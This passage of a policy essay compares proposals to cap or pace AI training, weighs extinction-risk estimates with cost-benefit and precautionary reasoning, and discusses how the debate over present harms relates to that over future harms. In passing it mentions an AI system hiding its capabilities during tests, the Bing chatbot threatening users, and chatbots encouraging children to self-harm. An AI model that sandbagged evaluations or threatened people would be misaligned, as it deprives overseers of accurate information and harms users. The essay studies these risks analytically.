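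The draft's prohibition would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for California's reporting rules. This reverses the advice of Heim and Koessler, who wanted stricter duties to come with higher thresholds. A run of 10^24 operations costs only about a million dollars, so the ban would also affect start-ups and well-funded universities. Scher and colleagues weigh this burden against a chance of extinction that many experts put at around 10%, and the burden looks small by comparison. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The respondents were judging a technology that does not exist yet, and the case for such a low cap depends heavily on how much weight their opinions deserve.

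Scher and colleagues also reject waiting for clearer warning signs before pausing. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control every computer that could run it as well as those that could train another. That would be far more intrusive than a limit on training.

### Caps of 10^25 and 10^27

Other plans put the ceiling higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list four plans that specify a ceiling, all from 2025: the MIRI draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, whose proposed system is called a "Compute Pause Button"; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

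| Plan | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above | Highest permitted computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None, but monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

At the rental prices used earlier, the largest permitted run would cost about $1.25 million under the strictest plan and $1.25 billion under the two most lenient. The gap reflects different assumptions about how well anyone can recognise a dangerous model.

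A ceiling of 10^27 operations, with licences required from 10^25, makes sense only if regulators can tell safe models from dangerous ones within that hundredfold range. Scher and colleagues think nobody can do that yet, so their proposal would allow no models larger than today's.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often use as an initial ceiling, above which a training run receives "higher scrutiny". Using the same figure for a prohibition assumes that any run large enough to need scrutiny should also be stopped. Al Ramiah and colleagues justify using compute with the common argument that tests cannot cover dangers nobody has imagined.

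Al Ramiah and colleagues would still use tests to adjust the ceiling. If a broad set of tests showed that a new model, trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, performed as well as older ones that needed 10^25, an expert panel could lower the ceiling from 10^25 to 4 × 10^24. These tests would only measure how much ability a given amount of compute now produces, so they would not have to detect a particular danger.

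Limits on speed can matter more than limits on total compute. *A Narrow Path* sets a maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. If that applies to the cluster doing the training, a developer at 40% utilisation would need about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, and a four-month run would end at roughly 4 × 10^25. The plan would then be much stricter than its headline limit on total compute. A speed limit also gives inspectors time to discover a forbidden run before it finishes.

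### Limits that do not count operations

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence, defined by its capabilities. According to the official summary, the ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, AI that could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. All advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The summary gives no threshold in computing operations for either the ban or the pause.

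A ban based on abilities would catch a dangerous system however little compute it needed. But a developer cannot be sure before training whether the ban will cover a model, and a court might find that some existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks. Scher and colleagues get around this problem by combining a ban on superintelligence, defined by its abilities, with compute limits. Their draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector has to prove only how many operations the developer used.

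In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law to slow it instead. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors, and would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

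Some outside evidence now supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

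The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has for now adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly short. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six of the length Amodei recommends would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures are upper limits on the delay, because the company's staff and older models can keep working on the next generation during each wait.

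OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the essay that Altman and Brockman published on the same day, would limit how intelligent AI can be relative to people, with limits that could change over time. It would also require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests defining those thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

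Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss in the scaling law. The corrected formula gives a perplexity of about 6.8 for a model trained with 10^25 operations and 6.6 for one trained with 10^26, so perplexity is closely related to compute. The advantage of a limit on perplexity is that it would still apply if a better method let a developer reach 6.6 with a tenth of the operations, whereas a limit on compute might not.

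Perplexity is an average, however, so it can hide a rare but dangerous skill. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The same article notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on the standards, whereas Amodei wants a law.

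Common Dreams reports that Casar considers a mere slowdown inadequate. Häggström agrees and, like the MIRI researchers, uses the image of a driver in fog. The main objections to a cap are Amodei's reasons for continuing.

### Lost benefits

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die during a halt of several decades who could otherwise have been cured.

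Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's models and could still build specialised ones. Training AlphaFold 2, for example, would fall well below their cap. This would preserve part of the benefit, but not the part Amodei hopes will come from general-purpose models much better than today's.

Whether a halt to AI training would prevent more deaths than it causes depends mainly on the probability of extinction. Suppose the risk is 10% and a 30-year halt would eliminate it. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the halt would prevent 800 million expected deaths, so it is worthwhile unless the delay causes more than about 27 million deaths a year. If the risk is 0.1%, that threshold falls to about 270,000 deaths a year, and delaying a few cures could cause more than that.

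A shorter halt would have fewer drawbacks, and it might be enough if AI itself could soon do the work of making AI safe, as some researchers hope. OpenAI's former Superalignment team worked toward this, and Anthropic still does. Scher and colleagues doubt it would work, because the first systems able to help might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might have dangerous goals. They accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer in case five years is too short.

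### Countries that do not join

Amodei's other main objection is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. WPXI reports that he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps two years before someone else did.

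The two sides agree that a unilateral cap would achieve little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Amodei seems to object to a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. If Amodei thinks it would, the disagreement is about diplomacy. Otherwise, Amodei has to rely on his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

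Scher and colleagues want China to help run the agreement, and expect other countries to join because of American and Chinese influence. Members would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, while outsiders would get no AI chips. The draft borrows much of its structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues say that a single superintelligence anywhere would be comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their own reasoning the agreement must work better than the treaty has.

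They admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would impose little burden and be useful even without the full agreement. Enforcement against a country that refused to stop would be much riskier. Members that tried to disable its data centres could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

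### Concentrated power

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would put AI chips under official supervision, let foreign inspectors read training code, and track researchers. Two governments would hold vetoes over the rules for everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian state could abuse some of these powers.

They reply that the alternative is worse. They estimate that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They propose limiting abuse of the agreement through narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research.

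The comparison persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who doubts that anyone will build it would be accepting inspectors to guard against ten all-powerful owners they don't expect to exist. Even someone who expects it might want more than two countries to hold the veto. The draft allows the council to grow, but leaves the choice of new members to negotiation.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

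The draft lets countries keep their AI chips so that people can continue using existing models. A government that abandoned the agreement could start training on those chips almost immediately. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each performed like an H100, a country with 1% of them would need about two weeks for a training run of 10^26 operations. If the stock doubled during the pause, a country with the same share would need about one week.

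A pause that ends as planned raises a related worry, often called compute overhang. If factories keep producing chips while nobody is allowed to use them for large training runs, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends. The pause would then replace several small steps, each of which people could study, with a single large one.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version that would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement would then need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. They rejected this version because it would also end the safe use of AI, and they rely instead on monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Their plan and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues both cap chip production to limit the number of chips in existence. Governments could also raise the training limit in stages.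 The longer countries delay an agreement, the more chips inspectors will have to find.

### Research that continues below the cap

A limit on compute does not stop people from finding better ways to use it. At the threefold yearly rate of progress mentioned earlier, a ceiling of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to hold abilities constant. If governments kept lowering the ceiling, as Yudkowsky suggested, they would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

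A sudden advance in AI design might undermine a compute ceiling without the warning that steady progress gives. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the ceiling became irrelevant.

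Their draft would therefore restrict research itself, banning work that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification but allowing specialised applications. They acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make a cap last. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections.

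The ban on algorithm research is the weakest part of the plan. Sastry and colleagues recommended governing compute partly because algorithms are so hard to control, so a cap that depends on suppressing algorithms loses much of the advantage of governing compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute recognises that AI could make the ban even harder to enforce. If widely available models could do AI research, inspectors would have to watch everyone with access to one, and interviewing a few thousand experts would no longer be enough.

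## Deciding about a harm that has no track record

A cap on AI training would have drawbacks that people could see within a few years, but the disaster its supporters want to prevent has never happened. Reporting and testing rules raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A government can multiply the harm by its estimated probability, guard against the worst outcome however unlikely, or wait for better evidence. A rule that looks worthwhile under one of these methods can look useless or reckless under another.

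### What a small cut in extinction risk is worth

American agencies routinely put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. They infer it mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If people will pay $1,200 on average to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them would together pay $12 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives official 2021 figures of $11.8 million at the Department of Transportation and about $12.2 million at the Environmental Protection Agency.

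The United States has about 340 million people. A rule that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would therefore be worth

340 million × $12 million × 1/100,000 ≈ $41 billion,

or $120 per person. A cut of 1 in 10 million would be worth about $0.4 billion, or $1.20 per person. Both figures count only Americans alive today. A rule costing $5 billion would be an excellent investment if it achieved the larger cut and a waste of money if it achieved the smaller one.

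The size of the cut depends on both how dangerous AI is and how well the rule works. The following numbers are invented, but neither column is absurd.

| | Hopeful view | Doubtful view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction without the rule | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of that danger from models above the threshold | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that the rule reveals the danger in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
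| Chance that officials then prevent the disaster | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Reduction in extinction risk | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| Value of the rule | $204 billion | $20 million |

Surveys and forecasting tournaments address only the first row. Nobody has measured the next three rows for any compute threshold, and here they account for a hundredfold difference in the rule's value. A rule could even increase the risk, for example if a developer relaxed its precautions because its model had passed a poor official test.

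The dollar value put on a life also matters. Richard Posner, an American judge, used a similar calculation to suggest that a particle accelerator called RHIC might not be worth running, because of the tiny chance that it would destroy the world. He estimated its net benefit at minus $100 million. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of such risks, calls his analysis fragile. Posner priced human extinction at $600 trillion by valuing each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubling the total as a "crude adjustment" for future generations. At $12 million per life, the total would be $72,000 trillion even without the doubling, 120 times his figure.

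### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Shulman and Thornley want governments to decide about catastrophes with this ordinary kind of analysis. They think public policy should not be based on Bostrom's argument from the value of humanity's entire future, which other longtermists (people especially concerned with the distant future) share. A government that acted on that argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges, and it would soon lose most voters' support.

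Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The benefits come to $646 billion even if each life is worth only $7 million and the total is discounted at 7% a year for ten years. Under assumptions they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

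On the cautious assumptions, the package must cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. To support the figure of 0.1, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of possible worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of them. The case for the package rests on this judgement. For pandemics they have a second argument that avoids such guesses. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and costs trillions of dollars, whereas there is no comparable record for AI.

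Their result also provides little evidence about compute thresholds, because the AI part of the package funds research on safety and governance, at up to $10 billion over the decade, and doesn't limit training. They warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures for diseases.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones looks only at AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount, but thinks it shows that large spending on a risk of this size is not strange.

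In his main scenario, there is a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption changes the answer as follows:

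| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% | 0% |

The drop to zero comes from a condition in the model. Spending is worthwhile only if, approximately,

e × T × W > 1

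where e is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk can be expected to cost, measured in years of GDP. In the main scenario this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With a tenth of the risk, W falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he says the right amount is far more than anyone spends now, and his modelling suggests at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year.

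Jones's effectiveness figures are assumptions, so a government cannot use his model to judge whether a particular safety measure works. The model also assumes that companies will develop AI, and calculates only how much to spend on making it safer. In an earlier article, he found that fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking for its benefits if it also reduced mortality. A government that accepted both results would spend heavily on AI safety but might still refuse to halt training.

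### How researchers estimate the chance of extinction

In both analyses, the probability of a disaster comes from expert opinion. Such opinion is commonly collected through surveys, in which many researchers each give an estimate, or forecasting tournaments, in which a smaller group of participants explain and debate their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on this subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly forecasting extinction, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

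| Source | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of machine-learning researchers, 2022 | Median 5% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment |
| Survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Median 3% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Median 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 |

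The respondents gave these answers before the agents' attacks of 2026 and before most of the recent progress in AI, so they can't be read as current opinion. The outcomes also differ, since people could lose control of their future without dying out. Shulman and Thornley, who rely on such estimates, concede that in an earlier survey researchers' answers changed implausibly with minor changes in wording.

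Opinions vary even more within each group than the medians do between groups. A quarter of the experts in the tournament put the risk at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Participants were paid to persuade others, but few changed their minds.

A third method breaks the disaster into steps, such as whether anyone builds human-level AI and whether it escapes control, and multiplies the probabilities. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, did this with a range of values for each step and got a best estimate of about 1.6%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several powers of ten. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, for example, the average is 3.7%, although the risk is at most 1% in two of the three cases. An expected-value calculation still uses the average, because the 10% case contributes most of the expected deaths.

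### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, critics of restrictions on AI development, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, and that none works here. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have a physical theory and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the institutions that control it. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend only with a good record on other questions.

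A forecaster's good record is very little evidence that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, yet by a common scoring method it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Under the same method, a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters.

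Their political objection is that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids the release of an open model must be able to explain the ban to the people who lose by it, and a forecast of a 3% risk is a poor explanation.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has an interest in the matter. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the weeks before it, some commentators still wrote that it would not happen, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70%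 on 11 February.

Forecasters of a war can watch troops gather, and within months they learn whether they were right. The example shows that numbers can summarise changing evidence, but not that anyone can forecast extinction. Hickman makes a better point, that giving numbers shows which events would change people's minds. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled attack on the power grid. Officials then know to watch for such an attack, even if they believe neither figure.

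Decision-makers also cannot avoid probabilities by declining to state them. A legislature that rejects a $50 million rule because the risk is too small assumes that the rule would cut extinction risk by less than about 1 in 80 million, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest against a policy that is worthwhile if the risk is 3% but harmful if it is 0.03%. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on the essay adds that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high.

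### Guarding against the worst outcome

Some people think extinction should be exempt from these calculations. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, treats ruin as an effectively infinite harm because the loss lasts forever. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so on this view no finite benefit could justify the risk.

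Every available policy carries some chance of extinction, so if any such chance makes the expected loss infinite, this argument cannot rank the policies. A world that gave up advanced AI, for example, might lack the vaccine or the early warning that would have stopped an engineered pandemic. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, written about particle accelerators, takes a more workable position. It accepts that avoiding risk has drawbacks and that officials must weigh them, but insists that the benefits of an experiment are never evidence that its dangers are negligible.

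Maximin is a more precise form of precaution. A decision-maker who follows it compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring probabilities. If a cap on training made extinction by AI impossible, and the worst result of the cap was slower economic growth, the decision-maker would choose the cap.

In his 2020 article *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the maximin rule, which says to eliminate the worst case, bad for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions. Eliminating the worst case can make sense if it is fairly likely, or if it is so terrible that even a small probability justifies the expense, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify the same precautions. Maximin adds to that analysis when extremely bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, or when nobody can assign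 probabilities at all. Even then, Sunstein warns, following the rule can be a mistake if precautions are very expensive or sacrifice very large gains.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of forecasts lends some support to a cap, because if nobody can assign a probability to extinction by AI, one of Sunstein's conditions for maximin holds. To oppose a cap, they would then have to show that it sacrifices too much or creates dangers of its own. They can make a fair case for both, since a long halt to AI training could delay cures for many diseases and might leave defenders weaker than attackers.

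Maximin is also a poor argument for existing laws. A duty to report large training runs at best makes extinction less likely and does not rule it out. The worst outcome is the same with or without the duty, so maximin gives no reason to prefer having it. Even the strictest cap has this problem, because a hidden data centre or a better training method could defeat it. Supporters of either measure have to argue that it lowers the odds of extinction, and they need at least a rough idea of how much.

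### Waiting for evidence

Governments could instead postpone the decision until they know more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report summarizes what researchers know about the risks but makes no specific policy recommendations.

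Advocates of evidence-based AI policy want strong evidence before governments adopt demanding rules. The best-known statement of this view is a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues. They proposed studying the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology. If 100 people could already make a certain weapon using a search engine, a model that raised the number to 101 would hardly justify a new law, while one that raised it to 10,000 would. A rule based on a mistaken idea of the danger can also stay in place after the mistake is corrected, because officials and companies adapt to it.

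Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that the existing evidence is biased and that governments will not get better evidence by waiting. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and a long run of success can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions led engineers to neglect warnings, and it exploded on the tenth.

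They compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which stressed scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They also note that five of the 17 contributors to the 2024 essay had industry ties that it did not disclose. Such ties are reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Many people who want more evidence also have no stake in an AI company.

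More usefully, the reply distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must document, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

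They propose 15 measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, reports on risk assessments and computing resources, documented shutdown procedures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Without such duties, they say, companies have a reason to avoid writing down dangers, because lawyers can use internal documents against them in court.

Casper and colleagues agree with critics that training compute can be a poor proxy for risk. But when a compute threshold only triggers registration, a mistake means that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended, which Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible" beside the possible harms. They give no figures for the cost of that paperwork, and their comparison assumes that registration helps prevent the harms.

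The two camps are now closer than the argument suggests. Prominent supporters of evidence-based policy have since called for laws that would make large developers disclose their safety practices and test results, while warning against relying entirely on training compute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, likewise says that reporting by frontier developers would greatly help research on shared risks. This agreement on reporting does not extend to caps, which are substantive rules.

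### Why a report needs less proof than a cap

The earlier values for American lives show how much more proof a cap requires. To pay for itself, a rule must cut extinction risk each year by at least its yearly cost divided by $4,080 trillion, the value of 340 million lives. The costs below are assumptions, and the cap is assumed to cost 1% of American GDP.

| Rule | Assumed cost per year | Cut in extinction risk needed each year |
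|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs | $50 million | 1 in 82 million |
| Testing of large models | $1 billion | 1 in 4 million |
| Compute cap | $310 billion | 1 in 13,000 |

To be worthwhile, the cap has to prevent about 6,000 times as much risk as the reporting duty. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of ending humanity could reasonably support the reporting duty, but would have to reject the cap even if it worked perfectly. If the yearly risk is 1 in 100, the cap is worthwhile if it removes a little under 1% of that risk. A reporting duty can also help prevent smaller disasters, so it may be worthwhile even to people who dismiss the risk of extinction.

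Reporting also helps a government decide later whether to impose stricter rules. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI is heading for a disaster worth $400 trillion, roughly the value of a tenth of American lives, and that a cap costing $1 trillion would prevent it. The cap's expected benefit is $400 billion, so it is not worth imposing on present evidence.

Suppose that company reports would reveal the danger in half of the cases where it exists, early enough for a cap to work. A government that waited for these reports before imposing a cap would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of spending $1 trillion to save $400 trillion, so the reports would be worth about $200 billion. They have this value because the government does not yet know whether it needs a cap.

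False alarms reduce this value. If the reports wrongly suggested danger in 1% of the cases where AI was safe, and the government imposed a cap each time, the expected loss would be $10 billion. At 20%, needless caps would cancel the whole benefit. This risk gives some support to companies that fear reporting as the first step towards harsher rules, although Casper and colleagues reply that such rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers.

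Supporters of an immediate cap doubt that the warning would come in time. If capabilities can jump without notice, or if a dangerous system hides its capabilities during tests, the reports may almost never reveal the danger. The reports would then be of little use, and the government would have to decide about the cap on the evidence it has today.

Reversibility also matters to the choice. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty after two years and lose little besides staff time. It can also lift a cap, but that would not help patients who had already died waiting for a treatment. Extinction would be more final than either loss. That is a good reason to pay for early warning, but a report that gives only the number of operations, without test results or incident records, provides very little warning.

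## Present harms, future harms and what lawmakers did

Officials who prepare for a future catastrophe also have to deal with harms that AI systems already cause or worsen, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, job losses and harm to children. Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention, staff and money away from these harms. Others reply that the same laws and public bodies can address both.

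### The distraction argument

An early version of the criticism replied to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, whose authors rejected the letter within days in a statement on the DAIR Institute's website (2023). They said it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse.

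They listed three harms the letter left out: companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale, synthetic media is spreading, and power is concentrating in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose training data and model designs. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers and the workers who filter disturbing output. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

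The journal Nature took the same side in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its two complaints, as summarised by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, are that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

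In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere, which develops language models, warned that compute thresholds could force companies' safety teams to work on "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks" instead of bias, misinformation and toxic output. It added that few models had reached the American or European threshold by July 2024, so the rules would miss the harms of existing models. Cohere conceded that a threshold above current models is sensible if the aim is to catch future dangers. It gave no figures for how much staff time the rules would take.

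These critics are worried about different things. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors and Nature's editors wrote mainly about public debate and regulation, while Cohere wrote about the working hours of safety staff. Press coverage of extinction doesn't necessarily take engineers away from work on bias, and the public may not notice the time engineers spend on compliance.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, question the argument that fear of extinction attracted investment in AI. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the increase in talk of extinction and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Even if fear had attracted the money, companies could have spent some of it on addressing present harms.

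### Shared institutions and tools

The philosopher Huw Price answers Nature by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that regulators have to deal with both, and that decisions made now may limit later choices. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, add that work on present problems could help prevent extinction. Noema's sceptical *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also suggests that focusing on present concerns would counter longer-term dangers.

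Several of the measures already described, including protection for whistleblowers, would help with both present and future harms. An office that receives reports of AI agents breaking into companies could also receive reports of chatbots encouraging children to hurt themselves. Records of training data would help researchers find texts on dangerous viruses or the source of a hiring bias.

It is harder to address both present and future harms with a compute threshold. Software that rejects job applicants unfairly may have needed a millionth of the computation that the thresholds specify, and a ban on discrimination by employers does not stop the theft of a model's weights. A regulator with ten examiners would have to divide them between present harms and catastrophic risk. Price's principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely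 ignore it. This is a reason to assign some examiners to catastrophic risk, but it does not determine how many.

How officials define AI safety can also lead them to neglect present harms. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), if the term meant only preventing catastrophes from future systems, research on present harms would automatically get lower priority, and governments would leave experts on those harms out of their deliberations. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

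### Experiments on public concern

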